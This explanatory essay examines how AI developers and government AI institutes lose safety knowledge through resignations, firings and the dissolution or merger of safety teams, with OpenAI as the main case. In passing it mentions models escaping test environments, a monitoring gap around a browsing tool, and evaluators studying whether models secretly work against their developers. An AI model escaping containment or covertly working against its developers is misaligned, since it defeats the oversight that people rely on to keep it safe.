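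A senior title does not guarantee influence either. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team (a group working on how to control AI far more capable than people), resigned in May 2024. He said he had disagreed with the company's leadership about its core priorities for quite some time and that his team had struggled to get computing power. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint that safety had come to rank below products. OpenAI lost a senior critic when he resigned, but by his own account he had already been losing arguments with its leadership.

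Standing also depends on whether people think it is safe to object. OpenAI may have changed what its remaining staff think about that when it dismissed Jasmine Wang, Korbak and Mikita Balesni on 1 October 2026. The fullest account is Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which reprints a *Wall Street Journal* article. OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher outside the company. It asked to see their personal phones, found that some of the three had exchanged disappearing Signal messages with him, and fired all three a week later. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to the press.

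OpenAI says the researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. In a note in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found more than the researchers admitted in their public letter, that people at OpenAI debate safety vigorously every day, and that the company has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

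The researchers dispute this account. Korbak says OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the nonprofit that investigated the Hugging Face incident, but told him only verbally and gave no details. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss with Greenblatt his proposal for keeping models' reasoning visible, and that he removed company secrets from it first. Wang says OpenAI told her that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove that access nearly a year earlier, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

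Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the effect on remaining staff depends on what they believe happened. Wang warned them, "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to raise safety concerns. Both are parties to the dispute, so their statements deserve some caution.

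Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three employees, its policy of keeping employment matters private has a drawback. Staff who know that colleagues lost their jobs over contact with outsiders, but not which contact, will sensibly avoid all of it. Korbak has asked developers to write clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors, and such rules would help regardless of which side is right about the dismissals.

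### Why several people who know a lesson may be no safer than one

A developer can protect its safety lessons against resignations by making sure that several people know each one. If 20% of its staff leave every year, any one person has a 36% chance of being gone after two years (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). If three people know a lesson and leave independently of one another, the chance that all three are gone by then is about 5% (0.36 × 0.36 × 0.36).

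The calculation assumes that nobody passes the lesson on, which is pessimistic, and that one person's departure makes the others no more likely to leave. The last column of the table instead assumes a 10% chance that something makes all of them leave together during the two years, such as a quarrel with management or a rival's offer to the whole group. It keeps each person's chance of leaving at 36%.

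| People who know the lesson | Chance all have gone, independent departures | Chance all have gone, with a 10% risk of a joint exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 13% | 18% |
| 3 | 5% | 12% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 10% |

Each additional person who knows the lesson cuts the risk of losing it by almost two-thirds if people leave independently, but if they are all on one team that might leave together, the risk never falls below 10%, however many of them know it.

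Safety staff at OpenAI have left in clusters. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight safety-minded employees who left between February and May 2024, two of them reportedly dismissed for alleged leaks. It also found that only three of ten listed contributors to a December 2023 Superalignment announcement were still at the company in May. If each had left independently at a rate of 20% a year, the chance of losing seven or more in five months would be about four in a million. That figure overstates the evidence for clustering, because a journalist writing about departures would pick a list with many of them, but no plausible correction would make the departures look independent.

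Of the remaining three, OpenAI reassigned Mądry that July, and Fortune (2024) listed Collin Burns among those who had left by late August.

One departure can lead to others, even without coordination, because each one changes the workplace for those who stay. Rosie Campbell, an OpenAI safety researcher, resigned in 2024 and said the company's culture had changed since many important colleagues left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*.

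In 2026, OpenAI dismissed three researchers together, calling them all into meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day. Their knowledge overlapped heavily. Balesni and Korbak had led a 2025 paper on monitoring a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, and Wang was a co-author. Leaders from OpenAI and other developers also co-authored the paper, so the general case for keeping that reasoning readable is in no danger of being lost. The three researchers' knowledge of how the argument had gone inside OpenAI that summer is harder to replace.

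### How many people leave

No large AI developer seems to publish turnover figures for its safety staff. The best-known retention figures cover all employees and come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public profiles. Its *State of Talent Report* for 2025 put two-year retention at 80% for Anthropic, 78% for Google DeepMind and 67% for OpenAI. Those rates correspond to yearly turnover of about 11%, 12% and 18%, so the 20% in the calculation above is slightly high for OpenAI and much too high for the other two. SignalFire also invests in AI companies and sells hiring help to its portfolio firms, though these interests don't obviously favour one developer over another.

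Figures for safety staff alone come from people who have left or from journalists. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune four months later that about 16 people there were working on the safety of highly advanced AI, down from about 30. This is a critic's estimate, and it depends on whom he counted. The Next Web cites Business Insider's count of 12 executives who left OpenAI in roughly the first eight months of 2026, but most of them did not work on safety.

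Departures from other developers have also been reported, usually in less detail. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that he did not specify why he was leaving, though he wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face incident, and warned that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity.

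CNN reported that three people who had worked on xAI's small safety team announced around the start of 2026 that they were leaving, without giving reasons. In a team that small, three departures at about the same time could remove most of what it knew. Far less is public about safety staff who leave Google DeepMind. That may be because the company retains staff better, or because they leave more quietly, since journalists are more likely to cover people who publish a letter.

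Public resignations are a poor guide to how much safety knowledge a developer has lost. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI in February 2026 over advertising in ChatGPT (Tech Brew, 2026), and her essay in *The New York Times* drew wide attention. But an engineer who leaves without any public statement may be the last person who knew why a test existed.

### What former employees may tell others

A former employee might still preserve a lesson by telling other people about it, but two kinds of contract limit this. A confidentiality agreement prohibits her from revealing the company's private information. Under a non-disparagement agreement, she may not criticize the company, even using only public information. The second is particularly bad for safety lessons, because it is hard to explain what went wrong at a former employer without criticizing it.

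From at least 2019, OpenAI required departing employees to sign lifetime nondisclosure and non-disparagement agreements or lose their vested equity, which was often most of what they had earned there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, refused to sign and said he had given up equity so he could speak. After Vox reported on the terms in May 2024, OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language.

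The following month, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind wrote in an open letter that confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns about risk. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the letter and related interviews for giving little detail. Kokotajlo's only specific allegation in *The New York Times* was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

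The signatories may have been vague because they knew a good deal that they could not lawfully disclose, or because they had general worries and few concrete incidents to report. The agreements prevent the public from knowing which explanation is right, and this also hurts a developer that has nothing to hide.

Some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how a model escaped from a test could help an attacker, and details of a model's design are very valuable to competitors. These agreements also don't stop a developer from consulting its former staff, since they restrict only what those people tell others. OpenAI could call Robinson to ask why he had worded a report in a certain way, though he might not want to help after writing that its culture is broken.

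### Lessons that move to a rival

Many safety researchers who leave one developer join another, so a lesson lost at one company may survive elsewhere. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had led its alignment work, went to Anthropic in August 2024 and to the startup Thinking Machines in February 2025. Lilian Weng, Heidecke's predecessor as head of safety systems, also joined Thinking Machines. In the other direction, Scandinaro worked at Google DeepMind until May 2025 and then at Anthropic for about nine months before becoming OpenAI's Head of Preparedness, according to Mint's *'Things to move fast'*.

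General lessons carry over best when staff move to a new employer. The engineer in the earlier invented case could tell her new employer to test a container's boundary from the inside. Her former colleagues would still need to know which old templates contain the faulty update rule, but that knowledge would be useless to the new employer. The new employer would also have to take her word for the general lesson, because she could not bring the incident report with her.

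A group that leaves together can take more knowledge than people who leave separately, because its members still know who knows what. When Dario and Daniela Amodei and several other researchers left OpenAI in 2020 and then founded Anthropic, they could carry much of that shared knowledge with them. A joint exit may therefore preserve the most knowledge for the field, even though it does the most damage to the old employer. That is of some benefit to the public, although it doesn't help people who use the old employer's next model.

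### When turnover does little harm, or helps

The best-known argument in favour of turnover comes from James March's *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (1991). March simulated an organization of 50 members trying to learn 30 facts about the world. The members began with random beliefs, and the organization had its own official beliefs, which he called the code. In each round, members adopted some of the code's beliefs, while the code moved towards the beliefs of members whose beliefs were more accurate. Once everyone agreed, learning stopped even if some of the shared beliefs were wrong, because there were no differences left to learn from.

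March then replaced some members in each round with newcomers who had random beliefs. The newcomers knew less, on average, than the people they replaced. But when members adopted the code's beliefs quickly, a moderate rate of turnover made the code more accurate in the end, because the newcomers disagreed with it and were sometimes right. When members adopted them slowly, enough disagreement survived without newcomers, and turnover only made the code less accurate. In a version where the facts changed over time, the organization's knowledge eventually deteriorated without turnover, because everyone had settled on beliefs that were becoming out of date.

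Turnover may help AI developers less than that last result suggests. AI changes quickly, and a new researcher may well see that a test designed for chatbots makes no sense for agents that run for days. But members left March's simulation at random, and the benefit came entirely from disagreement. Leike and Robinson left because they disagreed with the company. If dissenters are more likely to leave and recruits are more likely to share management's views, turnover reduces the variety of views that made it useful in the simulation.

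In March's model, the organizational code also readily learned from the best-informed members while they were there. At a real developer, someone has to ask these people what they know, and often nobody does until they have given notice.

In *Managing the Impact of Employee Turnover on Performance* (2008), Zeynep Ton and Robert Huckman tested whether following standard procedures limits the harm from turnover, using 48 months of data from the stores of a large American retail chain. On average, stores with higher turnover had lower profit margins and worse customer service. But higher turnover did not hurt performance in stores whose managers insisted on the company's standard procedures. The harm was concentrated in stores whose managers tolerated deviations.

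This is encouraging for routine safety work. If managers insist that every launch team runs the same boundary check, the check should survive many resignations. But Ton and Huckman limited their conclusion to settings where performance depends on repeating known tasks, and a shop assistant's work is much more repetitive than deciding whether a model's strange behaviour is a warning. Standard procedures also stop protecting a company when managers don't have time to enforce them, and Chen told OpenAI's staff in July 2026 that release cycles had become much shorter.

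## What is lost when a safety team is dissolved or merged

A developer that dissolves a safety team without dismissing anybody keeps every member's know-how. It can still lose safety lessons, because some depend on things that no member has alone. The team has a mandate to look for certain dangers, a backlog of unresolved concerns, and tools that several members maintain. The launch process requires the team's approval, and people elsewhere in the company know to bring it their questions.

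### A dissolution in which nobody loses a job

Suppose management splits the seven members of the containment team from the earlier invented case among three product groups, with three people joining one group and two joining each of the others.

A safety team's mandate ends the day its members move to other teams. An engineer who used to spend her week looking for holes in test environments now has a product to ship. She still knows how to find them and will probably help if a colleague asks, but nobody expects her to look for them unasked. Her new manager can hardly blame her for missing a hole in another group's environment.

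When a safety team is dissolved or merged, its backlog of unresolved concerns is probably the easiest thing to lose. An unresolved concern may be recorded only as a single line in a tracking system, such as "browsing tool may bypass the proxy, ask networking", whereas a solved problem usually leaves behind a rule or a test. Handovers tend to cover projects, so they can miss suspicions that haven't become projects. A concern about one product may follow whoever joins that product's group, but a concern that involves two products has no obvious new owner. It may also be more dangerous, since neither group can see the whole problem.

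The tools keep working, but each of the three groups copies the boundary test and adapts it to its own environment. When one group adds a missing route to its copy, the other two copies stay the same. A year later, the company has three tests with the same name that check different things.

Somebody also has to edit the launch form, which still requires approval from a team that no longer exists. Deleting the step would attract attention, while naming the head of the product group as the new approver looks routine. But that change gives the decision to the person who most wants to launch.

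Knowledge of whom to ask lasts longest. People who remember the team will keep writing to its former members for months, and only new hires won't know to do so. This knowledge therefore disappears gradually as staff turn over, and by the time its loss causes trouble, few people will connect it with the reorganization.

Seven people form 21 pairs, and only five of those pairs still work in the same group after the move. The people in the other 16 pairs can still talk to each other, but they now need a reason to, because they no longer see each other at the same meeting.

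### Knowledge held in the links between units

In *Architectural Innovation* (1990), Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark explained why such links matter. They distinguished knowledge of a product's parts from knowledge of how the parts work together, which they called architectural knowledge. Once a design has settled, firms seldom think about architectural knowledge. It becomes part of which groups talk to each other, what they discuss, and which information they have learned to ignore.

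"Architectural Innovation", a 1990 paper by Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark, drew its evidence from makers of photolithographic aligners, machines that help print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Leading firms repeatedly lost their position when a new generation of machines arrived, even though much of the technology was familiar. Kasper Instruments had done well with aligners that pressed a patterned mask against the wafer. A later type left a small gap between the two, which made the mechanism that set the gap much more important. Kasper treated the new machine as the old one with a gap added. When customers complained that it was inaccurate, the firm blamed the way they handled the wafers. When Kasper's engineers examined a rival machine from Canon, they dismissed it as a copy of their own.

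Keeping a model inside a test environment poses a similar problem. Whether the model can get out depends on how its abilities, its tools, the network rules and the monitoring interact. Specialists could each check their own part correctly and still miss that the browsing tool runs outside the monitored network. People who discuss all these parts together every week are more likely to notice.

But Henderson and Clark's argument also supports some reorganizations. Kasper failed because its way of working preserved an outdated understanding of the product. A developer that formed its safety teams around chatbots may have the wrong teams for agents that work for days, and keeping those teams would preserve their blind spots. New links take time to form, though, so a company that reorganizes every year may keep breaking them before they are of much use.

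In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure* (2003), Roberto Weber and Colin Camerer used a laboratory experiment to test how a merger affects shared understanding. One member of each small "firm" described pictures of offices so that a colleague could pick them out. With practice, each firm developed its own shorthand and became much faster. When the experimenters merged two firms, performance fell. The participants had expected the merged firm to do better than it did, and they blamed the newcomers from the other firm instead of the difference in shorthand.

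The experiment used a simple task and a brief merger, so it cannot show how long the damage lasts. Still, safety teams also use shorthand. If one team says a model "passed" when the team tried for a week and found no escape, and another says so when an automated test returns no errors, a merged group may take months to discover the difference.

### How OpenAI has rearranged its safety work

OpenAI has the longest public record of such changes. Its head of trust and safety, Dave Willner, stepped down in July 2023. Later that year, the company gave up looking for a replacement and divided the work among three teams, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). The teams were Superalignment, Preparedness, and Safety Systems, which would work on deploying advanced models safely.

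OpenAI's Superalignment team was the first to be dissolved. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it aimed to solve the central problem of aligning superintelligent AI within four years and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team lasted about ten months. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI said it was integrating the group's work more deeply across its research. John Schulman took over the alignment work and left about three months later.

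Fortune reported that OpenAI's Superalignment team never received the 20% of computing power it had been promised. Other researchers could continue the team's experiments, but after it was dissolved in May 2024, no team remained to ask for the rest of the computing power. A company can easily forget a promise to a particular team once that team is gone, even if it never formally withdraws the promise.

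OpenAI then broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and the team advised on whether the company and the world were ready for it. The team's head, Miles Brundage, resigned because he wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, but his reasons for leaving don't explain why OpenAI broke up the team.

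The economists on Brundage's team went to Ronnie Chatterji, OpenAI's new chief economist. Fortune (2024) noted that Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going. He wrote in his farewell message that they would join various teams and that he was helping to transfer some projects to Mission Alignment, a new team under Joshua Achiam. He also wrote that he had told executives and the board much about the gaps he saw in OpenAI's preparations. Those gaps were in effect his team's unfinished work, and OpenAI has not said publicly who took charge of them.

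Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the Mission Alignment team on 25 September 2024. By February 2026, OpenAI had disbanded it too and moved its seven employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. OpenAI described the change as routine reorganization, and Achiam became the company's chief futurist.

The two main accounts of the dissolution of OpenAI's mission alignment team describe the team differently. Platformer wrote that OpenAI had created it to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quoted OpenAI's description of work to keep its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI may have lost little technical knowledge if the team mostly explained the mission to colleagues, but the loss could be more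 serious if the team also worked on the systems.

Work can be hard to trace after a team is dissolved. An OpenAI employee who wanted to know in late 2026 what became of a project that AGI Readiness began in 2024 would have to follow it through two dissolutions. Brundage, who led AGI Readiness, may have passed the project to Mission Alignment, whose members later moved to other teams. The project may still be well run, but neither team's former head works at OpenAI any longer. Achiam, who led Mission Alignment, had left by August 2026, according to The Next Web.

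In the July 2026 merger of safety and research under Mia Glaese, by contrast, the safety teams presumably kept most of their duties. They lost their head, Johannes Heidecke, but OpenAI named Saachi Jain as interim head. Stan points out that the merger was the second time in under two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research leader.

Glaese already worked on safety as head of alignment. The merger may ease the coordination problems that Mark Chen gave as his reason for it. According to PYMNTS, he also wanted safety work to have a more direct role in launch decisions. But the safety and research teams now both answer to Glaese. When a safety team wants more time and a research team wants to continue, she can settle the disagreement faster than two separate executives could, and people above her may never hear about it.

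### Whether OpenAI still has a Preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The company called the change "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI denies disbanding the team. A spokesperson said the company has research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, ETV Bharat, 2026).

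The two sides agree that the work continues and that senior specialists are responsible for separate areas of risk. The Next Web, which added the denial above its original article on 18 August, notes that neither side disputes the assignment of biological and cyber risks to senior staff in existing teams. It also reports that nobody appears to have lost a job. As of 18 August, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

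The disagreement is largely about what counts as a team. OpenAI still has one if a team is a set of specialists who report to the same executive, but its statement doesn't establish that the specialists have their own head, whose only job is to weigh these risks together. The statement names Jain, but she is responsible for safety as a whole. The arrangement also resembles the one from early 2025, when OpenAI had already spread the work across several teams. The main change in July may therefore have been the loss of a dedicated head, a post OpenAI had filled only in February.

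When OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety, Altman said he planned to work with Scandinaro on changes across the whole company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety*. Each research leader may well know more about one area than Scandinaro did, but a cyber specialist has less reason than he had to ask whether the biology tests share a flaw with the cyber tests.

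OpenAI was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework, the rules that the Preparedness team had worked under. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the rewrite came after a new model, Astra, neared the framework's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. The new rules may be better, but the people most likely to remember the reasons for the old thresholds were changing jobs at the same time.

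The strongest evidence for OpenAI's side is that it slowed work on Astra early that August because of Astra's cyber capabilities. This is what the Preparedness process was for, so at least part of the process had survived. But OpenAI has not said who made the decision, and it came only days after the reported dissolution, when the specialists would still have known one another's work and whom to call. It does not show whether the arrangement would work as well after two years of turnover.

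OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and from there to the public. This requirement gives safety a fixed place in the launch process, whatever the company calls its teams. The document also says that the Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, "may" review the company's judgements, but it is less clear about when the committee must do so. A committee that sees only some cases will find it harder to compare them.

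Two outside accounts of the dispute already contain mistakes that would mislead a later researcher who relied on them. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its AI-generated entry, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, presents the dissolution as a fact and omits the denial. *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*, a report by the Italian news agency Adnkronos, calls Preparedness the third safety team to disappear in two years, even though it lists three others.

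### Teams at other developers

Microsoft made a similar change in two steps. *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams* (Schiffer and Newton, 2023) reported that the company's ethics and society team had about 30 members in 2020. In October 2022, Microsoft reassigned all but about seven of them. An executive told the staff that the team was evolving and that more of the work would happen inside product teams. Microsoft eliminated the rest of the team in March 2023.

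Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which writes company-wide rules and principles, but lost the ethics and society team, which knew how to turn such principles into design decisions and helped product designers do so. Former members said colleagues often found it hard to apply the principles. Cutting the team from 30 people to seven had also made it easier to eliminate, because a smaller team can do less and its absence causes less disruption.

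Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. It moved most of the members to its generative AI product group and others to AI infrastructure, and said they would continue to support responsible AI work across the company. This is close to the invented case, since Meta aimed to keep the people and bring them nearer to its products. In April 2024, Google gave a similar reason for moving its responsible AI teams from Google Research to Google DeepMind, where they would be closer to the people building its models. But Google moved whole teams, which probably preserved more of the working connections among their members.

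In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization, which reviews products for privacy and other problems, because automated checks could do more of the work. Like the automated test in the invented case, such checks cover only what their designers thought of. The reviewers who handled unusual cases by hand would have been well placed to notice a product the checks were not designed for.

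Public reports about xAI and Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 mostly cover departures and contain little about how either company organizes its remaining safety staff. The public record is therefore not enough to conclude that OpenAI reorganizes much more than its rivals. OpenAI's former employees talk to journalists more often, and its teams had memorable names. A developer without a team as well known as Superalignment can spread the same work across the company without outsiders noticing.

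### One central team or specialists in every product group

The argument for a central team starts with the need to assess a launch's combined risk. Suppose that the leaders for cyber, biological and self-improvement risks each estimate a 2% chance that a launch will cause serious harm in their area, and each considers that acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such harm is nearly 6% (1 − 0.98³). Somebody with authority over the launch has to calculate this and decide whether 6% is acceptable too. A central team does so routinely, while three specialists in separate groups may each approve the launch without discussing their estimates with one another.

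A central team can also hold groups to the same standard and notice when two of them make the same mistake. Its members don't depend on a product manager for their next promotion. And outsiders know whom to hold responsible, which The Next Web considers an advantage of the old Preparedness team.

But people can ignore a central team. The Next Web also warns that colleagues may file warnings with such a team and then do nothing about them. Its members may see a design only when it is almost finished, when changes are hardest to make. Superalignment had a public mandate, two prominent leaders and a promise of computing power but still had trouble getting the resources it wanted, and remembering every past lesson would not have helped it much.

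Specialists inside product groups can act sooner. A specialist who attends the first design meeting can suggest running the browsing tool inside the monitored network. That change may take an afternoon then, but a month if it is made just before launch. She also learns things that never reach a formal review, such as which tests her colleagues don't trust. Many security departments have moved their specialists closer to engineers for these reasons.

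Working closely with a product group also makes a safety specialist less independent. She shares her colleagues' deadline, and her manager may gradually fill her week with product work. If she leaves, the group might replace her with a product engineer, since she was already doing that job half the time. Each of these choices may be reasonable on its own, so a company can lose its safety specialists without deciding to.

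In *Structural Recombination and Innovation* (2015), Samina Karim and Aseem Kaul studied American medical companies that merged internal units. They found that merging units could improve innovation when the units had good, complementary knowledge, but that it also disrupted existing capabilities. Their patent data are a poor stand-in for safety lessons, because a company can count the inventions a merger produces but not the accidents an old team would have prevented.

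A central safety team seems better than scattered specialists at preserving lessons. If managers ignore the team's warning, it usually still exists, and an investigator can find it afterwards. If specialists are scattered and nobody connects two halves of a problem, nobody writes a warning that the company could later learn from.

A developer can combine the two by placing specialists in product groups but having them report to a central head of safety, who keeps the backlog and can delay a launch. OpenAI's description of its research leaders, all of whom report to Jain, could fit this model, depending on how much time she has to compare their findings and whether they raise problems with her before or after settling them with the product team.

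### What outsiders cannot see

The most useful evidence about a dissolved team would be its handover files, which would show how many concerns were open on its last day, who accepted each one and how many were still open a year later. Launch forms from before and after the change would also show whose approval replaced the team's. No developer seems to publish such records. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a reorganization was careful, since the company announces either way that the work will continue elsewhere.

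In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that give a few outsiders more access than before. Staff from these organizations will work inside the company as "embedded assessors". According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, they may see some of the same material as OpenAI's researchers, including source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents, so in principle they could find a test that nobody maintains any more.

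Evaluators without access to internal conversations are less likely to learn that nobody took over a concern, because staff mostly discuss such things informally. Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". But Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the organizations seem able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who contacts it but is not on an approved list.

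OpenAI says that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. These are fair points about a new programme, but an employee who remembers an abandoned concern may not be on the list, and assessors can't ask for her unless they know about her.

Apollo may also be unable to publish what it learns. Under its terms, which thezvi reproduces, Apollo cannot publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that nobody had taken over her old team's backlog, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or a document that proved it. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how this limited its conclusions. Apollo's six staff also have four months to study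 whether models might secretly work against their developers, which leaves little time for the history of teams.

A government can demand records that a journalist or an assessor cannot, but a company may still disclose little. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas about its loss-of-control incidents mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, even the state has had trouble finding out what happened in the incidents, let alone which team once had the job of preventing them.

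## How renaming and restructuring affect government AI institutes

A government AI institute could retain safety lessons that developers forget, because it tests models from several companies and has no product to launch. But government bodies also lose staff and reorganize. Between February 2025 and November 2026, the US institute changed its name twice and lost three directors.

### Research on forgetting in government

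Scholars of public administration call the problem institutional amnesia. Christopher Pollitt wrote in *Institutional Amnesia* (2000) that public bodies seemed to be getting worse at using their own past, even though they could store far more information than before. In *Bureaucracies Remember, Post-Bureaucratic Organizations Forget?* (2009), he argued that long careers, stable offices and orderly files help a traditional bureaucracy remember, and that a more flexible body with short contracts and frequent restructuring loses much of that help. His work relies mainly on theory and examples, and explains how such a body might forget without measuring how much it does.

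For *Explaining Institutional Amnesia in Government* (2019), Alastair Stark interviewed about 100 people from ministries, parliaments and civil services in the UK, Australia, Canada and New Zealand. That year, he and Brian Head also applied the idea to policy making in *Institutional Amnesia and Public Policy*. The main causes of amnesia in this literature are reorganization, staff churn, poor records and political change. Interviews are a good way to find causes, but people can't report lessons that everyone has forgotten, so interviews can't give a rate of loss like those for shipyards and ambulance companies.

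Political change can also erase safety lessons. A new government may have won office by promising to undo what the last one did, and it can throw out a useful lesson along with the policy it came from. Shipyards and car suppliers have no real counterpart to this, since a new manager there wants her predecessor's repairs to keep working.

A 2025 article in the *Journal of Public Administration Research and Theory* studied what happened to the knowledge behind IT projects in 94 US federal agencies. According to *Organizational Memory Loss* (2026), an essay in a business newsletter, its main result was that turnover significantly disrupted projects when knowledge rested mainly with individuals, while agencies that had built it into processes, communication structures and repeatable workflows kept their continuity. The essay gives no figure for the size of either effect, so it is evidence only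 of their direction. The result is consistent with what happened at the retail stores where strict use of standard procedures protected performance from turnover, but not at the car suppliers whose routines lost knowledge faster than their people did.

AI institutes probably resemble the agencies that depended on individuals. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher who studies how to evaluate AI agents, pointed out in the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting to the White House* (2026) that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods check only the result, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, and miss any serious mistake it made on the way. Until an institute settles on a way to examine every step, much of its method is known only to the people who do the testing.

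### Dismissing staff by length of service

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in early February 2025, soon after Donald Trump returned to office.

Later that month, the administration was planning to dismiss 497 probationary employees across NIST. Probationary employees are still in the trial period of a federal job, usually the first year or two, when they have weaker protection against dismissal. In *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, Frazier (2025) cited an Axios report that the plan might "gut" the institute.

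The figure of 497 comes from a plan for the whole of NIST, including people working on semiconductor subsidies, and is not a count of AI staff who left. The AP wrote in November 2026 that the centre had experienced departures, but did not say how many or when. The plan is therefore good evidence that the institute's memory was under threat, but it does little to show how much was lost.

Dismissing the newest employees removes a larger share of staff from a young institute than from an established organization. Suppose that in the past year an old laboratory hired 80 of its 1,000 employees and a new institute hired 30 of its 40. If the trial period is one year, dismissing everyone on probation removes 8% of the laboratory's staff and 75% of the institute's. With a two-year trial period, the US AI Safety Institute could have lost everyone it had recruited from outside government, since it was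 about 15 months old in February 2025.

The difference in lost knowledge would be even larger. At the old laboratory, the newest employees know the least about how it works, and many colleagues can teach their replacements. At the new institute, the newest employees wrote the first test procedures and negotiated the first agreements with developers. Some may have joined with ten years' experience at a company or university, but the rule counts only their time in the federal post.

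Replacing them would also be slow. Frazier noted that a wider federal recruitment drive had hired 250 AI practitioners by October 2024, and that officials had long complained of losing candidates to better-paid jobs at private laboratories. Many of the 497 people due to be dismissed were not AI experts, so he overstated the loss when he compared the dismissals with the 205 people who, by his count, received AI doctorates in 2022. But he was probably right that seeing how insecure the jobs were would make potential recruits hesitate to join the government.

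Frazier also considered the argument that removing staff who were more cautious about AI would help the new administration pursue its own policy. He replied that NIST carries out policies that others set. If so, an administration that wants faster AI development still needs people who can judge whether a test of a model's hacking skills is sound.

### From safety institute to standards centre

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2025) described CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and joint research on commercial AI systems. CAISI would stay within NIST and keep working with NIST's other AI programmes.

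The Commerce Department presented the change as a break with the past. In an announcement quoted in ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security*, it claimed that others had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. Some supporters of testing outside government still approved. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said CAISI's focus on security vulnerabilities and model evaluation showed an understanding that innovation and security go together. He added that lawmakers now had to give CAISI enough resources and authority.

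Much of the old institute's work carried over to CAISI, which still tested models for dangerous capabilities. CAISI renegotiated the old institute's agreements with developers to fit Lutnick's directives, then used them as the basis for new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The old institute's records also survived. A NIST publication list includes its draft guidelines and its joint pre-deployment test with the UK institute alongside CAISI's later work.

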